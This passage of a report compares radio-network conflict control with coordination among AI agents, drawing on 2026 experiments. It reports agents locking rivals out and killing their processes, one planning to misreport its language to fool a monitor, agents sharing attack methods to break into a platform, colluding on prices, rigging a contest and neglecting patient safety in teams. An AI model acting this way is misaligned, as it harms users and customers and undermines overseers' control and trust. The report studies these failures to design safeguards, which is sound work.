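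General language models therefore belong in the slow tier for now, and the radio results suggest that keeping them there does little harm to service. Li and colleagues simulated 21 cells with moving phones, in which a language model set the policy and a conventional xApp tracked the radio conditions. In their main test case, they detected no increase in broken service promises when they used the slow models instead of the fast one. When they had the models set priorities for every cell once a second, service did not measurably improve, and in 5 of 28 comparisons it got worse.

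Slow models cause queues. When requests arrived at two per second, two of the interpreters could not keep up, and 5% of requests waited more than 20 seconds for one and more than 34 seconds for the other.

An arbiter also needs a longer dwell time when agents take longer to think. Li and colleagues cite a system of language-model agents that takes 11.8 seconds to handle one request. Suppose such an agent shared AURA's cell, where the dwell time was 8 seconds. A proposal that arrived 9 seconds after the last change would pass the arbiter's check, even though the agent had read its measurements almost 3 seconds before that change.

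### Four features that the lessons depend on

In their survey, Wadud and colleagues argue that conflicts have the same structure in all three generations of network automation. The generations differ in how much the operator can observe and enforce. Giving AI agents broader authority can weaken the operator's ability to do either.

| Feature | Radio controllers | AI agents with broader authority | Lessons that need the telecom feature |
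|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Listed parameters | Whatever their accounts and tools allow, including new programs | Finding conflicts by comparing commands; conflict graphs |
| Measure of success | KPIs | Often goals that people dispute or cannot measure | Predicting and scoring each request |
| Authority | One operator, which can switch a controller off | Often several users or companies | Fixed priority; removing a harmful controller |
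| Feedback | Usually seconds or minutes | Sometimes weeks | Dwell times; undoing a change that made things worse |

None of the lessons in the last column depends on radio technology. Two agents that set the number of servers in one company's cloud account have all four telecom features, so the methods should work there with little change, but an agent that negotiates contracts for one of five partner firms may have none of those features.

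The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) sorts deployments into governance tiers and devotes a separate chapter to agents under "singular governance". xApps that one operator buys from ten vendors still belong in that group, because the operator can remove any of them. Ten customers' shopping agents on one website do not, because the website can block an agent but cannot set its goals.

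Some lessons don't depend on these features. Controllers that are stable alone can be unstable together whenever they react to the same quantity. A participant can gain by misreporting what it wants whenever others rely on its report. An optional check puts whoever uses it at a disadvantage, in a code repository just as on a RIC.

### Too many corrections, or none at all

AI agents have shown an instability closely resembling that of identical controllers. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

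Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choice, so in radio terms, each new copy adds to the total gain. When 30 of them started a software project at the same moment, 18 created a branch with the same name.

Giving each agent a different number to act on can help a group complete more jobs. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that shared resources and could complete at most eight jobs. With one model, groups completed an average of 6.00 jobs when no agent received a number, 5.12 when all nine received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different one. With a second model, the average rose similarly, from 5.04 to 7.25. Different numbers did not help a third model, which ignored them and made the same choice in every condition.

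Unlike radio controllers, AI agents also fail by leaving a problem to somebody else. A handover optimiser, for example, always responds to a high failure rate. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of 4 to 16 researchers an agent with jobs to run on a shared computing budget. In one case, the jobs needed 288 million tokens (the units of text that a model generates) and the budget was 100 million. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% with one model and from 82% to 25% with another.

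Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) traced this behaviour in more detail in *Aligning AI Teams*. Their agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Reaching the 95% target meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents could not meet both goals.

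A single agent usually favoured the patients. A team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, caught far fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for two other models, and only about 1 and 5 for two less capable models. Team members were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice the missed patients, or to try to fix the problem when they did notice it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams.

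The 84% figure warrants some caution. Another language model, which had access to each run's outcome, labelled the behaviours from the transcripts, although it had to quote evidence for every label. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained the gap for only one model. All the agents were versions of Claude.

A telecom-style arbiter would not have helped the sepsis team, because no two programmers requested incompatible changes. The complete program could be unsafe even if each module was acceptable. The team lacked a check of the combined result, which telecom researchers have also rarely tested.

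### What restored coordination

Conversation alone did not reliably fix the problem. In the sepsis task, a group chat partly helped two models, and having agents review each other's work did not close the gap. Two measures worked best in combination. The manager wrote a document stating the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer became safety lead, with authority to change any file. Either measure alone gave uneven results, but together they brought the teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task and close to it on the recommender, except with one model that remained 8 points behind.

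Paliskara and colleagues compared teams in which each agent served one user with a single agent, the coordinator, that served everyone. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5:

| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for all | One agent each, with messages | One agent each, without messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Queue for merging code | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% | not given |
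| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | about 81% |

Messaging helped greatly with the computing budget but did harm in the clinic. The clinic's agents could already read shared patient notes, so the team without messaging still had access to information. In many of the messaging team's failures, at least one agent had all the necessary facts, but the team booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Three standing instructions, including one against offering urgent patients alternatives such as a later day, raised the messaging team's success rate to 95.3%, above the coordinator's.

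The merge queue gives the clearest support for fixed priority. Four users each wanted a correction added to the same software before a deadline, and there was not time to test them all. Teams merged the more valuable correction first in only 19–49% of pairs, compared with 97–100% for the coordinator. When teams received the release manager's priority order and a lead agent dropped the last item at the start, they reached 97% of the best achievable value. Opus 5 teams did about as well with the list alone. These tests covered three scenarios with five runs each, but they suggest that capable agents can apply a ranking themselves once somebody with authority has written it down.

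A different remedy worked for agents that edited one shared food order or travel booking. In each case, one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request was sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed runs, but that agent had read it in only 47–67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with various changes:

| Rerun of failed cases | Request honoured, Opus 5 | Request honoured, Sonnet 5 |
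|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order while the agent has unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

The agents had acted on old information, as radio controllers do when they act before their last change appears in the measurements. Giving one agent control over the order did not correct this, but a mechanical check did, without ranking the agents' requests by importance.

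### When agents can change the contest itself

Radio controllers can overwrite each other's settings, but they cannot disable each other's accounts, as some AI agents can. Anthropic gave three agents incompatible instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. Over four hours, agents locked rivals out and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the rivals' processes. One agent planned to have its version report that it was written in a rival's language, so that the rival's monitoring program would leave it alone.

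That trick would defeat most telecom methods for detecting conflicts, since they assume the network's measurements are accurate. A load balancer can misreport its goal to an arbiter, but it normally cannot alter the count of dropped calls. If an agent can edit the monitoring software, the owner needs measurements that the agent cannot change.

AI agents can also copy each other's methods, whereas a radio controller learns from another, if at all, only through changes in the network. In 2026, OpenAI agents that shared an unsanctioned message board broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the agents became more capable by using attack methods that others had posted on the board. The foundation knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group.

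An arbiter that examines requests one by one would miss this spread. Rejecting one agent's harmful action does not remove the method from the message board, and the next agent may use it somewhere the arbiter does not cover. An owner would also have to monitor what agents tell each other, and the radio literature offers little guidance on how to do that.

### Two agents and one cloud budget

Suppose a company's website runs on 30 servers, each costing $2 an hour. Its traffic would fully occupy 24 servers, so the 30 are 80% busy. A performance agent adds four servers whenever they are more than 75% busy, and a cost agent removes four whenever they are less than 65% busy. Both agents check every five minutes, but a change takes ten minutes to appear in the measurements.

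| Minute | Measured use, no arbiter | Servers after the check, no arbiter | Servers after the check, 12-minute dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 34 | 34 |
| 5 | 80% | 38 | 34 (second increase rejected) |
| 10 | 71% | 38 | 34 |
| 15 | 63% | 34 | 34 |
| 20 | 63% | 30 | 34 |
| 25 | 71% | 30 | 34 |
| 30 | 80% | 34 | 34 |

Any number from 32 to 36 would satisfy both agents, but without an arbiter the count swings between 30 and 38 indefinitely. With a dwell time longer than the delay, the count settles after one change.

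The agents can also clash over a different setting, the budget. Say the limit is $80 an hour. At minute 0 the website is spending only $60 an hour, so the cost agent proposes lowering the limit to $60. The performance agent asks for 34 servers, which cost $68 an hour. Either request is feasible alone, but not both together.

An arbiter can catch this conflict if the agents declare the effects of their requests. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang require this in AURA, where each proposal also carries a priority class and an expiry time. The arbiter doesn't need to know how an agent reached its decision, so a simple rule or a language model could use the same form. Here, the performance agent would declare that its request adds four servers and $8 per hour in spending. If the company ranks service above savings, the arbiter grants that request and rejects the $60 limit, explaining that $68 is currently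 needed.

The cost agent might then propose a limit of exactly $68. If the arbiter accepts, the performance agent cannot add a server when traffic next rises. AURA's cell similarly settled with no free capacity. The company could keep a reserve that the cost agent may not reduce, or let an agent propose more servers and a higher limit together.

The arbiter should also hold the only credentials that can change servers or budgets. Otherwise an agent could skip the request, as an xApp can in O-RAN SC's published procedure, and start servers directly.

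### Effects that no agent can declare

Now suppose the performance agent may also edit the website's code. It rewrites a database query to make pages load faster. The rewrite needs no new servers, so the agent declares no effect on the budget, and the arbiter approves the change. A month later, the new query turns out to omit some customers from a billing report. The agent's declaration was honest, but the agent had no information about the report, and the arbiter had no entry for it.

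This resembles an implicit conflict in a radio network, but there is no clear limit to the possible effects. A network operator can record that carriers affect throughput and monitor that relationship from then on. But recording the connection between this query and that report does little to prevent the next unexpected effect, because the next edit may affect something else.

Slow feedback causes a separate problem. If the cost agent saves money by keeping backups for a week instead of a month, nobody may notice the harm until someone needs an old file. A dwell time would have to outlast that delay. Even if the effects always appeared within two weeks, the agent could change the setting only 26 times a year. A real failure might take much longer to appear.

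The company can still divide the agents' authority. The arbiter could decide alone on servers and budgets, where it knows the effects and can reverse them. Code changes could go first to a small share of users and revert automatically if errors rise. Changes that are hard to undo, such as deleting backups, could wait for a person's approval. The company would lose much of the speed that made the agents attractive, and it would still have to recognise which group each action belongs in.

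### Can agents that talk do without a central arbiter?

Radio controllers need an arbiter partly because they usually cannot explain themselves to each other, as language-model agents can. In Anthropic's experiment with incompatible instructions, 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, often after the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted. Teams that knew the release manager's priorities also coordinated well without a lead. On this view, owners should tell agents about one another, give them shared priorities, and decide centrally only the disputes that remain.

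In the same experiment, the outcome depended heavily on the model. In most runs with two older models, the conflict ended by force or never ended. More capable models were not consistently more peaceful, since Mythos agents often locked the others out before negotiating. An owner who cannot choose every agent on a shared system should not rely on the agents to reach a truce.

Communication can also help agents cooperate in ways that harm others. When Anthropic had agents set prices for competing sellers and gave them a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched each other's prices through a public list. This coordination benefited the sellers at their customers' expense, so a lack of conflict among agents is not always a sign of success.

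A truce may not be what the users wanted. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled their dispute with a speed contest between the programming languages. One agent privately looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, although no user had agreed to the contest.

The main reasons to favor a central arbiter are that the coordinator got better results and that leads were successful. A lead told to rank jobs by value outperformed the coordinator when four or eight users shared the computing budget, but not when sixteen did. A central decision is also easier to audit than hundreds of messages.

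But if a central arbiter stops, every agent that depends on it stops too, unless the system has a safe default, as a base station does when its RIC fails. The arbiter can also become a bottleneck, like the slow interpreters in Li and colleagues' study. If it runs on the same model as the agents, it may share their errors. An arbiter written as fixed code avoids sharing the model's errors but can check only what its designers anticipated.

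A shared coordinator also concentrates power. A mobile operator owns the network and has a recognised right to rank its goals. But when agents represent different people, whoever ranks their requests decides whose interests take priority. The coordinator must also read everyone's requests, which rival companies would probably not allow.

The experiments suggest using the least powerful arbiter that corrects the particular failure. For the food orders, a check for unread messages was enough, and nobody had to decide whose meal mattered more. But the computing budget was too small to cover all the jobs, so somebody had to rank them.

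When agents have no common owner, the company that runs the shared resource is the most likely arbiter, because every request already passes through its system. A cloud provider or booking site could enforce limits and waiting times without learning much about users' goals. But it could also favour the agents it sells, and users of rival agents might have no way to check.
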